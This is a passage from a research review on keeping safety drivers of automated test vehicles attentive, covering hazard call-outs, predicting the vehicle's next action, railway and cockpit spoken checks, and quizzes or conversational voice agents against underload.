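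This task differs from commentary in that people can pause and do not have to forecast anything. It is based on the "think aloud" method, which psychologists developed to learn what people are thinking without disturbing the thinking.

Helman is sceptical of the result because Crundall and Underwood did not report checking that their hazard perception test could tell novices from experienced drivers, as researchers usually do. The test may therefore not have been sensitive enough to detect a delay. He adds that a description that causes no trouble in a laboratory might still cause trouble on the road, where the driver also has to control the car. This second objection applies less to a safety driver, who is not normally steering.

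Hughes and Cole argued that describing what one is already attending to should require no extra processing, and they are sometimes cited in support of the view that speaking aloud does not slow hazard detection. Their 1986 experiment supports this only weakly because, as Helman describes it, it measured what people mentioned and not how quickly they detected hazards. People also said less while driving than while watching a film, which should not have happened if describing a scene took no effort.

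Young and colleagues explain their results by contrasting description with commentary. Commentary modelled on an expert's also requires the speaker to talk without pauses and predict what other road users will do. Both speaking groups had shorter fixations, so the researchers infer that they talked a similar amount, which makes prediction the more likely explanation.

The instructions weaken this argument. The researchers had told the untrained speakers to say what might happen, with examples such as a pedestrian stepping out, so their explanation works only if those speakers largely ignored that instruction. It seems at least as likely that the effort of copying an expert caused the trouble. Someone who has just heard a fluent half-hour commentary may worry about leaving things out, search for the right phrase and finish a sentence they should have abandoned.

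Counting the words, pauses and predictions in recordings of each group could settle whether prediction or imitation slows people. The answer matters because a safety driver's commentary consists largely of predictions about the vehicle. If prediction is the cause, the most useful part of the commentary also slows detection the most. If imitation is the cause, a fleet could avoid much of the delay by letting drivers use their own words.

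### From road clips to a test vehicle

The 2017 experiment probably makes commentary look worse than it would be for a safety driver. Its three tests contained 30 hazards in 29 clips, which lasted about 40 seconds on average. Participants knew that something was about to happen, so the silent groups had little chance to lose attention. An experiment like this can show whether talking impairs hazard detection, but not whether it keeps anyone alert on a dull road.

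The decline that commentary is meant to prevent takes longer to appear. In *Mind the road*, a simulator study, responses in a hazard detection task slowed slightly over time in partly automated driving but stayed fairly stable in manual driving. Longer drives would be needed to test whether fewer lapses would make up for a delay caused by speaking.

A quiet road also leaves more time for talking. Rann and Almor found that hearing and answering the recorded voice significantly worsened average tracking over a four-minute session when the target moved fast, but not when it moved slowly. A safety driver on an empty suburban street may therefore lose little by giving a commentary, while on a crowded city route the conditions would be closer to those of the Nottingham experiments, or more demanding.

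Being told to speak continuously probably worsened the effect, because the participants had not practised stopping when something urgent appeared. A fleet could tell its drivers that watching comes first and that they may stay silent at a difficult junction.

A company testing automated vehicles shouldn't assume that its safety drivers will put driving ahead of speaking without training. Helman reviews two experiments in which people did so, maintaining their driving while doing worse on the verbal task. In one, by Bowdich and Groeger, accuracy on the verbal tasks fell by 7% to 11% while driving between traffic cones was unaffected. But *Dual-task costs of listening while driving in older and younger adults* reports that, under some conditions, driving suffered proportionally more than listening. The researchers point out that such a cost need not make driving unsafe.

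Nobody in these experiments had to supervise an automated vehicle. Checking its response to each hazard while talking could well increase the cost.

How much a delay matters depends on the failure. If a van is blocking the lane 100 metres ahead, the driver will watch for several seconds to see whether the automated vehicle slows, so noticing the van 0.4 seconds late may make no difference. But if the vehicle swerves without warning, as Avride said its vehicles could, the same delay leaves the driver 0.4 seconds less to take over.

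Like a safety driver, someone watching a driving video in the laboratory is not steering. Mackenzie and Harris, in *Eye movements and hazard perception in active and passive driving*, found that people scan the road less when driving in a simulator than when watching a comparable video. Results from video studies may therefore not hold for manual drivers, but safety drivers may scan the road more like the video watchers.

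The effect of experience is the hardest to predict. The trained speakers spoke for only about 15 minutes. Practice on the scale of a police course should make commentary easier, so the experiments may overstate how much speaking slows a skilled commentator's detection of hazards.

Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment by McKenna and Farrand that Helman reviews, drivers had to generate random numbers during a hazard perception test. Scores fell by about 10% for novices and about 25% for experienced drivers. Horswill and McKenna suggest that hazard perception takes effort even for skilled drivers, whose performance can fall further when they are distracted. Generating random numbers has nothing to do with the road, so commentary may not have the same effect, but a fleet cannot assume that its best drivers would be unaffected.

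Helman concludes that commentary interferes with driving even for advanced police drivers. His police evidence comes from interviews with instructors and questionnaires given to trainees, and neither measures how fast an expert detects a hazard while talking. Young and colleagues raise a related concern about police pursuits, in which a driver without a passenger may have to describe the risks to the control room by radio, and they call for careful research into the effect. Police drivers would be a good group for testing whether long practice removes the delay, especially if researchers compared the same drivers speaking and silent on the same roads.

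## Short hazard call-outs and predictions of what the vehicle will do

Much of the trouble with a running commentary seems to come from constantly having to decide what to say next. Hazard call-outs remove most of that work because the fleet operator sets the words in advance. Predicting what the vehicle will do can also give the safety driver a point by which it should have responded. Nobody appears to have tested either technique on people supervising an automated vehicle, so the case for them rests on how supervisors fail and on spoken checks in other jobs.

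### Building a call-out protocol

A fleet operator first has to choose which events require a call-out, and its own incident reports are a good place to start. A company with Avride's incident record might require one before every lane change and for anything stationary ahead. Almost any operator's list should include pedestrians and cyclists near the vehicle's path.

The wording comes next. A fixed order of object, place and expected behaviour spares the driver from composing a sentence. For example:

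| Event | Call-out |
|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead in the lane | "Cyclist, ahead, slow" |
| Van parked partly in the lane | "Van, right edge, move out" |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crossing | "Pedestrian, left kerb, stop" |
| Vehicle signals a lane change with a car alongside | "Car, left side, wait" |

These phrases are illustrations, because no developer of automated vehicles appears to have published the ones it uses. The closest source is the guidance on test drivers from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. AVSC (2019) recommends that crews communicate concisely and talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle, but it lets each company choose the words.

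Because the driver is silent the rest of the time, call-outs should cause less dual-task interference than the clipped commentary in the Nottingham experiments. But they do little about underload. A safety driver on an empty road at six in the morning has nothing to call out, and that is when attention is most likely to drift. Someone listening also can't tell whether a silent driver has seen nothing worth mentioning or has stopped looking.

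A fleet could avoid this problem by requiring call-outs at certain places as well as for hazards, so that the driver says "crossing, clear" at every pedestrian crossing on the route. A missing call-out would then be obvious on a recording. But the driver would speak more often, and might soon start saying "clear" out of habit.

### Predicting the vehicle's next action

Suppose a test vehicle is travelling at 30 miles per hour and a cyclist has stopped in the lane ahead, waiting to turn. Action prediction would go like this:

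1. The safety driver notices the cyclist and decides what a correctly working vehicle would do, which is slow down and stop.
2. The driver picks a landmark short of the cyclist, here a white van parked at the kerb.
3. The driver says, "Cyclist, ahead, slow by the van," and covers the brake.
4. If the vehicle has not begun to slow when it reaches the van, the driver brakes.

Like the lamp post in the sample commentary, the van lets the driver make the decision in advance, so the driver only has to check whether the vehicle is slowing.

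By a rough calculation, a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour needs the landmark to be within a stretch of about 7 metres, which it covers in half a second. A vehicle that brakes gently from that speed, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 45 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, needs about 38. If the van is more than 45 metres from the stopping point, the driver will take over from a vehicle that was about to brake normally. If it is less than 38 metres away, the driver will stop too late.

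If the driver has already decided to brake, their reaction time might fall to one second, which would double the margin to about 14 metres. The one-second figure is a guess, because nobody has measured it. Even with that margin, few streets have a landmark in exactly the right spot, so a driver using this technique has to choose an early one and accept some unnecessary takeovers. If a company criticises its drivers for those takeovers, they will learn to choose later landmarks.

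The driver also needs to know how the current software behaves. AVSC recommends briefing crews on software changes and known limitations at least daily, and training them on a closed course where the instructors know what the vehicle will do. Both would help drivers make realistic predictions. For example, if an update makes the vehicle brake later, the landmarks drivers used last week would be too early.

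### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car

The best reason to think that drivers' expectations matter, as well as where they look, comes from a Swedish test-track study. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 Volvo employees supervise an apparently self-driving car for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. None of them developed automation or worked as test drivers. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a full garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The supervised car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 people (28%) hit the object.

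The researchers had told all participants to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary. Sixty of them had also taken a 30-minute class, with videos, which explained that the car would not detect some obstacles, but 16 of those 60 still crashed. Reminders kept people's eyes mostly on the road, but requiring hands on the wheel made no clear difference to the number of crashes. Nine of the 30 people who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who took the same class but could take their hands off.

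Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to time each person's reactions. They compared 46 people who afterwards reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation with 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, which was briefly visible from a crest before the car in front hid it again. But the high-trust group typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust group. All 21 people who crashed were in the high-trust group. About half of them never steered, and one reported having thought the car would steer around the bag.

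Participants rated their trust after the event, so some who had just hit a bag may have reported high trust because that would explain why they hit it. Looking at the road mattered too, and Pipkorn and colleagues note that 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. The obstacles were also harmless, and a few participants said hitting them would probably not have been dangerous. Safety drivers, whose job is to expect failures, might do better. Still, the study shows that even after a class on the car's limitations, a person can look straight at an obstacle and wait for the car to deal with it.

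A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), supports the same conclusion. People supervising hands-off automation began their first evasive manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving manually. The researchers found one difference in how soon people looked at a hazard, but suspect it arose by chance.

This evidence supports only part of the case for action prediction. The people who crashed in Sweden had already predicted that the car would avoid the object, and saying so aloud would not have corrected the mistake. They lacked a point at which to stop waiting for the car to act, so a fleet that adopts predictions without a deadline may gain very little.

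A landmark would not have worked in the Swedish scenario either. The object came into full view about 60 metres ahead, but a driver who reacted and braked as in the cyclist example would need about 67 metres to stop from that speed. The driver would have had to decide what to do when they first saw the object from the crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it, and to tie the decision to an event: "Bag in lane. If he moves out and we don't, I steer."

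No published experiment appears to have asked people to state an automated vehicle's next action and then measured whether they took over sooner. In the closest study, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise failures that had warning signs. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner for those failures than for ones without warning signs, and changed how they monitored as the failure approached. This is encouraging, but all 16 were trained, so the study can't separate the effect of training from that of the warning signs, which give even untrained people more time to react.

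Young and colleagues suspect that forecasting slows people who give a commentary. If so, it makes sense for safety drivers to predict what the vehicle will do only for events on the call-out list, and to include the landmark only for the few that could end in a collision.

### Spoken checks on the railways

Train drivers in several countries already use a similar technique. In 2005 Arriva Trains Wales, where a large number of trains had passed red signals, worked with the consultancy Halcrow to develop risk-triggered commentary, in which drivers speak only when risk rises. Lavelle's *Reduce the risk with risk-triggered commentary* gives the example of a driver who passes a yellow signal and might say "signal yellow, red ahead".

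The fullest account of this technique in practice is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Signal ME45 passed at danger involving suburban passenger train TP43* (2021), an investigation of a Brisbane commuter train that passed a red signal in January 2018. According to the report, Queensland Rail made the technique compulsory for its suburban drivers in 2011. An alarm sounds in the cab as the train approaches any signal that is not green, and the driver must then state the signal and the intended action, and keep repeating them until the action is complete. The company reasoned that people may forget a message they do not repeat within 10 to 20 seconds.

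Train drivers control the train, so like manual drivers they are stating their own plans. An alarm also prompts them to speak. A safety driver has to notice a cyclist before calling it out, so call-outs can't help a driver who has missed the cyclist altogether.

There is little evidence that the commentary prevents errors. A 2015 audit at Queensland Rail examined 13 cases in which a driver had passed a red signal, and none of the drivers reported using the commentary at the time. But the audit would have found the same thing if hardly anyone used it when alone. Nobody knew how often drivers used it on the approaches that ended safely, and there were about 31,000 approaches to red signals for each one passed. Some managers said that no driver had ever passed a red signal while using the commentary, but colleagues gave examples. A 2013 review by the company found no empirical study of the technique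 on the railways.

Sato and Bowler, in *Investigating an effective method of using Risk Triggered Commentary Driving*, later tried it with nine British train drivers in a simulator. The drivers repeated "next signal is red" every two seconds on some runs and whenever they felt the need on others. In questionnaires, they said they preferred to choose when to repeat it, but this does not show which version led to fewer errors.

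Test fleets may learn more from Queensland's difficulties with commentary than from its statistics. After the Brisbane incident, the company coached the driver in the commentary, but the driver took so long to say the words that the train had almost reached the next signal by the time they finished. Another driver described a trainee who was so busy commentating and calling out track features that they drove past a station. Instructors disagreed about whether the exact words mattered and even about when drivers had to speak.

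Queensland Rail has since simplified some of the phrases and added situations that require them, such as level crossings and temporary speed limits. The ATSB accepted these changes in *Implementation of risk triggered commentary driving (RTCD)* (2021) but remained concerned about making the technique compulsory in all situations. New Zealand's transport accident commission, by contrast, recommended on 24 March 2026 that the rail operator KiwiRail include the technique in crew training and make sure that crews use it (TAIC, 2026).

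Japanese railway workers use a different method, known as pointing and calling, in which a driver points at a signal and says aloud what it shows. In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, described by the engineering society EMBS, people doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they took no precautions. The figure usually quoted for pointing and calling together is 0.38, about 84% lower.

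The effect is large enough to take seriously, but the participants were carrying out a task themselves, not supervising a machine. The method also suits checks in which a person knows what to look at and has to read it correctly, so it would work better for calling "light, green" at a junction than for noticing a child running out between parked cars. British drivers in Sato and Bowler's simulator thought the method more useful when several signals were in view, though its effect was small. A safety driver would probably have to leave out the pointing, since it takes a hand off the wheel.

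### Call-outs in the cockpit

Airline pilots' work is closer to a safety driver's because they supervise an autopilot for most of a flight. One pilot flies or manages the automation while the other monitors and calls out deviations from the plan, such as a wrong speed or too fast a descent. Airlines also set a height, often 1,000 feet, by which an aircraft approaching to land must be stable. If it isn't, the crew should abandon the landing and go round again.

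This works much like the white van, since the crew knows beforehand where to check and what to do if the check fails. The method's weakness is that crews sometimes land from unstable approaches anyway. As with police commentary, the long use of these call-outs doesn't show how many errors they prevent. Pilots who take over usually have plenty of time to fix a problem, except near landing, as the technologist Brad Templeton points out in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), but a safety driver often has only a couple of seconds.

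### One speaker or two

A safety driver working alone speaks to nobody, or at best to a recorder. Speaking aloud may still help the driver think, but nobody corrects a wrong call-out, and the driver can easily stop making them. The Brisbane driver had passed three practical assessments that recorded correct use of the commentary, but later told investigators that he or she did not normally use it. Queensland Rail had no way to check whether drivers used it when alone. A test fleet could check with a microphone in the cabin.

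AVSC recommends having at least two people in the vehicle during early testing, with clearly divided duties and each free to raise concerns. In Templeton's description, one person watches the road while the other mainly watches the software but looks up fairly often. He thinks having a colleague in the vehicle makes the work less boring and makes the main driver unlikely to drift off completely. Uber had stopped using a second operator before the Tempe crash.

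A second person can catch a mistake that the first missed. In *Pointing and Calling*, published by Nippon.com, a Japanese railway worker recalls nearly sending a train off a minute early. The driver noticed the error and waited.

Each person may rely too much on the other. Suppose that either would miss one hazard in ten when working alone. If their lapses are unrelated, they will both miss only one hazard in a hundred. But if having a partner makes them less careful, so that each misses three in ten, they will both miss nine in a hundred, which is hardly better than one careful person. Their lapses are also probably related, since the same dull stretch of road affects them both.

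Asking the second person to confirm each call-out may not prevent this. If one person says "cyclist, right", the other's reply of "seen" can become a reflex. The Brisbane driver pressed a button to acknowledge the alarm before the red signal and could not remember doing so. The ATSB concluded that this was almost certainly an automatic response, made without properly checking the signal.

A better confirmation would give the first speaker new information. The safety driver could say, "Cyclist, ahead, slow by the van," and the second operator could check the software's display and answer "tracked" or "not tracked". If the answer is "not tracked", the driver can brake at once instead of waiting to see whether the vehicle slows by the van. "Tracked" is less useful, because software can detect a cyclist and still fail to slow down, so the driver should still brake if the vehicle has not slowed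 by the van. The second operator also needs a word that requires no confirmation, such as "brake", for hazards the driver has not mentioned.

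## Whether quizzes, conversation and button presses counter underload

A safety driver who calls out hazards has little to say on an empty road, where underload is most likely. Light tasks such as quizzes or conversation could keep the driver engaged there because they don't depend on anything happening outside. People who do such tasks usually report feeling more awake. Researchers have less often tested whether the tasks also help them notice hazards or take over control, and several of the experiments on automated cars did not require participants to watch the road.

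### Quizzes and games for people who are driving

In the early experiments, people drove simulators manually. Oron-Gilad, Ronen and Shinar had 12 professional truck drivers complete five drives in *Alertness maintaining tasks (AMTs) while driving* (2008): one with no task, one with music and three with different tasks. Trivia questions stopped their driving from getting worse and made them more alert, judging by heart-rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). A working-memory task made them slow down and feel more tired. The least demanding task, a choice reaction-time test, left them sleepier and less aroused.

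All three tasks gave the drivers something to do, so the content of a task evidently matters. Most of the drivers preferred trivia, which may partly explain why it worked. In a second experiment, too, people who played trivia drove better, and the drive felt shorter to them.

Gershon and colleagues (2009) called their trivia game an interactive cognitive task, the name Waymo now uses for its own version. Ten people drove for 140 minutes twice, once with the game starting after an hour. Arousal, self-rated alertness and driving improved as soon as the game started, but only while it ran. Atchley, Chan and Gregersen, in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, note that the drivers' lane keeping and heart-rate variability changed together, which suggests they really were more alert.

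In *Preventing drowsiness accidents by an alertness maintenance device* (1999), Verwey and Zaidel report that people who drove with an electronic games device felt less drowsy and had fewer incidents and accidents, and that those they did have came later in the session. Incidents and accidents matter more than how alert drivers feel. However, many of the errors were crossing a solid line or leaving the road, which are mistakes a drowsy person makes while steering. A safety driver is more likely to fail by not noticing the vehicle's mistake.

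### Talking late in a long drive

Paul Atchley and Mark Chan tested whether a verbal task works better if people save it for the end of a drive. In their first experiment, a drive of about half an hour, people kept their lane better when the task began late. They then extended the drive to 90 minutes in *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued*. Twelve people each drove it once in silence, once with a verbal task in every ten-minute block, and once with the task in the last block only. The task was to listen to 20-second stories and retell them, which took about four minutes per block.

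When the late task began, the car's typical side-to-side deviation in the lane fell from 49 to 41 centimetres, compared with 46 for people still driving in silence. But people who had talked in every block did about as well, at 42. At 75 miles per hour, they also followed the car in front more closely, at about 33 metres instead of 38.

Atchley and colleagues later used a simpler task, in which drivers heard a word and said the first word that came to mind. They randomly assigned students to four groups and analysed ten from each, excluding 29 others because of equipment failures or movement that spoiled the brain recordings. In the last ten minutes of a 90-minute drive, the group that had just begun the task wandered by 38 centimetres, down from 51. The figure was 55 for the silent group, 49 for the group that had done the task on and off throughout, and 46 for the group that listened to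 a radio show.

The late group's brain recordings also shifted toward greater alertness, but at the end of the drive they differed significantly only from the radio group's, not from the silent group's. Speaking may itself have shifted the measure, because jaw muscles produce electrical activity that can resemble the brain waves counted as alertness. However, the group that talked during the first ten minutes showed no such shift.

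Talking also impaired recall. After the drive, people who had talked on and off throughout recalled 34% of the billboards they had passed, compared with 64% for the silent group. The late group also recalled 64%, but it had driven in silence for eight of the nine blocks, so this does not show that late talking is harmless. Chan (2008), in *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task*, had already found steadier lane keeping but poorer recall, and doubted that the benefit made up for the poorer recall.

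Lane keeping is hard to interpret as a measure of alertness. At the start of the later experiment, when nobody was tired, drivers who were talking already wandered less in their lane than silent drivers. Atchley and colleagues suggest that talking distracted them from the small steering corrections that people new to a simulator tend to overdo. They still think the late improvement reflects alertness, because the brain recordings changed with it. That is plausible, but a driver can hold a lane steadily while noticing less of what is beside it.

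### Quizzes and voice assistants in automated cars

In automated driving the car keeps the lane, so researchers need a measure other than lane keeping. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues gave 56 BMW employees two motorway rides in a simulator. On one ride they answered multiple-choice quiz questions on a tablet in the centre console. On the other they watched the tablet for the letter p among similar letters and touched the screen when it appeared. After 25 minutes the car prompted them to take over because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

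Sleepiness on the Karolinska scale rose during the letter task and did not change significantly during the quiz. An eye tracker showed the same pattern in the share of time people's eyes were closed. Yet takeovers did not differ significantly between the two tasks. Before the accident, people took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond after the quiz and 2.7 seconds after the letter task. For the sensor failure, the averages were 2.3 and 2.5 seconds. One person crashed after each task.

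The experiment shows that a quiz is less tiring than a dull task, but not that it is better than no task, because every ride included a task. Participants also had to look at a tablet for both tasks, which a safety driver could not do. The researchers thought longer rides might produce a difference in takeovers.

Voice assistants leave the eyes free. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several simulator studies. Bier and colleagues (2019) compared trivia questions linked to the drive with a co-driver and with neither. Both delayed fatigue, and the questions kept people more engaged over time. Huang and colleagues (2024) found more arousal in brain recordings when people chatted with a language-model assistant, whether often or rarely, than when they had no one to talk to.

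In a study by Mahajan and colleagues, people spent 30 minutes in a simulated automated car that would ask them to take over if necessary. Every three minutes they heard a recorded message, such as a hazard alert, a mock reminder or general conversation. They were less sleepy than people who heard no messages, and they had no microsleeps (involuntary sleep lasting a few seconds). Large and colleagues reported similar effects from a voice assistant controlled by a hidden experimenter.

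Cockram and colleagues also write that people with Mahajan's assistant were 39% more likely to take over successfully. This is the most favourable takeover result for any light task, but the title of Mahajan's paper describes a model of takeover time, so the 39% may refer to how quickly people took over rather than whether they succeeded. Some of the assistant's messages were hazard alerts, which could help for reasons unrelated to underload.

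### Two minutes of conversation on a test track

Cockram and colleagues tested a voice agent in a real car and presented the study at the CHI conference in April 2026. Forty people, with an average age in the fifties, rode in a Renault prototype that drove itself around a closed track in Queensland at up to 50 kilometres per hour. A trained safety driver sat beside them. Participants could take their hands off the wheel and do some other activities, as long as they were ready to take over when asked.

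In the first half hour, participants had short documentaries to watch and received three takeover requests. Then the safety driver turned off the video, and the car drove seven dull laps of about three minutes each. At the start of the sixth lap, an agent called Zoe talked with 25 of the participants for 120 seconds, while the other 15 rode in silence.

Zoe ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, an old model by 2026, and generated its side of the conversation live. It asked participants what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife near the track. The researchers programmed it to remind people that the road came first and to stop if the conversation became a distraction. Describing the surroundings this way resembles commentary driving, but a voice prompts each remark and the driver doesn't have to keep talking.

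Participants rated their sleepiness before the drive and at the start of the fifth and seventh laps. The average across both groups rose from 3.15 to 4.29 by the fifth lap. By the seventh, it had fallen among participants who had talked to Zoe and risen further among those who had not. The groups differed significantly only in this last rating, as one would expect if the conversation caused the difference. The effect was medium to large by the usual conventions.

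The last rating was taken about a minute after the conversation ended, and nobody measured how long the effect lasted. Zoe's questions included "Are you feeling alert and engaged?", which may have influenced how people then rated themselves. Because the other group heard nothing, a beep or a remark from the safety driver might have worked just as well. Average sleepiness before the conversation was just below the middle of the scale, although yawning and slow blinking were common.

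Video recordings give some support to the ratings. People looked around more and fidgeted less after talking to Zoe, though some still yawned and blinked slowly. The researchers noted which behaviours occurred but not how often. In interviews, nearly everyone said the agent could wake a driver up, but some found it dull or distracting. One person in the silent group, who tried Zoe after the drive, worried that a question about the surroundings might make people look away from the road to find an answer.

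Every participant faced another takeover request on the last lap, but the paper does not report the results. The study therefore shows that a single two-minute conversation can briefly make people feel more alert, but not whether it makes them readier to take over or how repeated conversations would affect them during a shift.

### Questions for people who have to watch the road

*Boring but Demanding*, by Mishler and Chen, reports the experiment closest to a safety driver's job. They asked 117 students to watch a 45-minute video from a simulated partly automated car and press the space bar whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. The students had no alerts to prompt them to look. A vehicle passed every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 crossed the line.

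One group of students had no extra task. A second group answered eight general-knowledge questions with a spoken yes or no, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The rest answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

Students who answered the general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. They missed an average of 1.4 hazards out of 68, while the other groups missed 3.7. The gap appeared mainly in the second half of the drive, when detection in the other groups had declined. False alarms did not differ significantly between groups, so the students who answered questions were not just pressing the space bar more often at random. But responses slowed about equally in all three groups, from 1.03 seconds in the first quarter of the drive to 1.11 seconds in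 the last.

It is surprising that such a small amount of questioning helped, and that the questions about the road did not. Mark Young advises choosing activities related to driving. Mishler and Chen think the questions about the road made students more engaged but also competed for their visual attention, so the two effects cancelled out. These questions required students to look at things on the right-hand side of the road, while the hazards came from the oncoming lane on the left. A question about the oncoming lane might have worked better. Zoe's questions about wildlife could also draw a driver's eyes away from hazards.

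The result is good evidence that a light task can reduce missed hazards, but the experiment favoured the task because the researchers never asked a question while a hazard was present. They therefore did not test what happens when a driver is thinking about an answer as the vehicle makes a mistake. The hazards were also easy to detect, and pressing a space bar is much simpler than deciding whether to brake. The experiment was monotonous, but it did not represent a quiet road, since a car passed every two seconds.

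### Takeovers after conversation or a memory task

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that makes light tasks look less important. Thirty-eight drivers rode in a simulated automated car with no task, while having a conversation, or while doing a memory task that involved comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier. A recorded voice then asked them to take over, either because a pedestrian had walked into the road and stopped there, or because a stopped or crashed car was blocking the left lane. Each driver experienced all six combinations.

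The researchers timed each manoeuvre from when the driver first used the pedals or steering wheel until the car had stopped or passed the hazard. With no task, drivers needed about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the blocked lane. For the pedestrian, conversation changed the time by less than half a second and the memory task by about a twentieth of a second. Neither difference was statistically significant. The type of hazard affected speed and braking more consistently than the tasks did.

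The difference between hazards is not very surprising, since a person standing in the road gives a driver more reason to wait than a stationary car in one lane. It doesn't mean a driver's mental state is unimportant, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of about two seconds in either direction for each task.

Braking was an exception to the general pattern. The researchers estimated that drivers with no task slowed by about 18 metres per second when braking for the blocked lane, compared with 12 or 13 after a conversation or the memory task. After a task, drivers may have steered around the obstacle more smoothly, or they may have been less cautious.

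A bigger problem for test fleets is that the timing began only once the driver had touched the controls, so it excluded any delay in noticing the hazard or reacting to the request. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too infrequently to measure the short delays that talking might cause.

Unexpectedly, drivers reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the memory task than with no task, and less effort with conversation. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching passively for something to go wrong may be a strain, and that a task gives drivers something definite to attend to. Drivers also had fewer bursts of sweating, a sign of arousal, when they had a task, but the rate per minute did not differ significantly, so the lower count may only reflect shorter periods with a task.

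### Feeling alert and noticing a failure

The results look much better for some outcomes than for others:

| Outcome | Better with a light task | No clear gain, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling alert | Trivia (Gershon); quiz compared with letter task (Jarosch and colleagues); voice agent (Cockram and colleagues) | Reaction and memory tasks (Oron-Gilad and colleagues) |
| Physiological arousal | Trivia (Oron-Gilad and colleagues); late word task (Atchley and colleagues) | Conversation and memory task (Azimi and colleagues) |
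| Lane keeping | Trivia (Gershon); late verbal tasks (Chan and Atchley; Atchley and colleagues) | Talking on and off did not keep it steady late in the drive (Atchley and colleagues) |
| Hazard detection | General-knowledge questions: fewer misses (Mishler and Chen) | Questions about the road; no gain in speed from either kind (Mishler and Chen) |
| Takeover | Voice assistant (Mahajan) | Quiz (Jarosch and colleagues); conversation and memory task (Azimi and colleagues) |

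People who feel awake aren't always paying attention to the road. Those who talked on and off for 90 minutes remembered few billboards, so they may have been awake but distracted. Sleepiness also doesn't necessarily predict a bad takeover, since the BMW employees were much sleepier after the letter task but took over just as fast.

The takeover request probably partly explains that last result, because it can wake a person up and so hide both the harm of underload and any benefit of a task that prevents it. Nobody appears to have tested whether a light task during a long automated drive helps people notice a silent automation failure and take over.

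Self-ratings can also fail to show a real benefit. The general-knowledge questions reduced missed hazards, but the students who answered them did not report significantly less stress or workload than the other students. A fleet that judges a quiz only by asking its safety drivers how they feel could wrongly reject or keep it.

Evidence from real roads conflicts on whether talking on the phone raises crash risk. Atchley and colleagues cite studies that found a fourfold increase in risk when drivers talked on the phone. Chan and Atchley cite analyses of commercial vehicles in which phone conversations did not increase the risk and apparently reduced it. Professional drivers may benefit from the stimulation on long hauls, but they also choose when to call and may do so mostly when the road is easy. Safety drivers can't choose the timing of a quiz that arrives automatically.

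### Whether a button press is enough

There is little evidence that button presses counter underload, although they are quick and don't require the driver to look away from the road. The truck drivers' reaction task was the least demanding of the three and made them sleepier. Touching a screen whenever the letter p appeared also made the BMW employees sleepier, and the researchers had chosen that task to tire them.

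Mishler and Chen describe a more encouraging result from air traffic control. In a study by Pop and colleagues (2012), people monitoring a simulated airspace had to click on each aircraft as it entered, and their performance no longer declined over time. The click made them look at the aircraft they were supposed to be monitoring, whereas the letter p had nothing to do with driving.

The equivalent for a safety driver might be to press a button on the steering wheel at each side road. This would be a silent version of the call-outs at fixed places, and could become just as automatic. The button press Waymo suggests for long inactive periods is not tied to anything on the road. It may still help detect that a driver has stopped responding, but the experiments give little reason to think it prevents underload.

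### How long the benefit lasts

In the trivia experiments, alertness improved only while the game was running. Oron-Gilad and colleagues state this directly, and Gershon's results are consistent with it. If that is generally true, a fleet would need to keep asking its drivers questions to keep them alert, and each question could distract them.

The eight general-knowledge questions seem to have had a longer effect. They came five or six minutes apart on average and took only seconds to answer, yet the students detected more hazards in between. Perhaps each question interrupted mind-wandering, which then took several minutes to resume. Students may also have stayed more alert because they knew another question was coming. A fleet could test this by varying the interval between questions. If expectation keeps drivers alert, very few questions might be enough.

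The role of novelty is harder to judge. Atchley and colleagues think the word task stopped helping people who did it throughout the drive because it was no longer new, but the late group may have driven better because it was talking more at the time. After the first ten minutes, the group that did the task throughout did it for only two minutes in each block, while the late group apparently did it for the whole of the last block. In the earlier experiment, everyone who talked in the last block did so for about four minutes, and people who had been talking all along kept their lane as well as those who had just begun.

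Cockram and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' reactions to the agent might change with more exposure. Some participants already found a two-minute conversation boring, and a safety driver would hear the same voice for months.

A truck-driving experiment by Drory (1985) came closer to the length of a shift. Participants drove a simulator for seven hours, and those who read the odometer aloud every 15 minutes drove better than those who did not. They must have read it nearly 30 times, so the task was unlikely to still be novel by the end. A dull task may therefore keep working if it is brief and infrequent. But these participants were steering rather than supervising automation, and reading an odometer means looking away from the road.

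## When to give a task and when to withhold it

A button press that rouses a safety driver on an empty highway could distract the same driver at a busy junction. A fleet can deal with this by giving tasks only when the drive demands little, or only when the driver seems to have stopped paying attention. Waymo applied for a patent covering both approaches in December 2018 and received it in October 2020. *Systems And Methods For Detecting And Dynamically Mitigating Driver Fatigue* (Hutchings, Mercay and colleagues, 2020) describes the design in detail. The patent describes how the system could work, but is not evidence that Waymo used these exact settings or that they helped anyone.

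### A schedule based on demand

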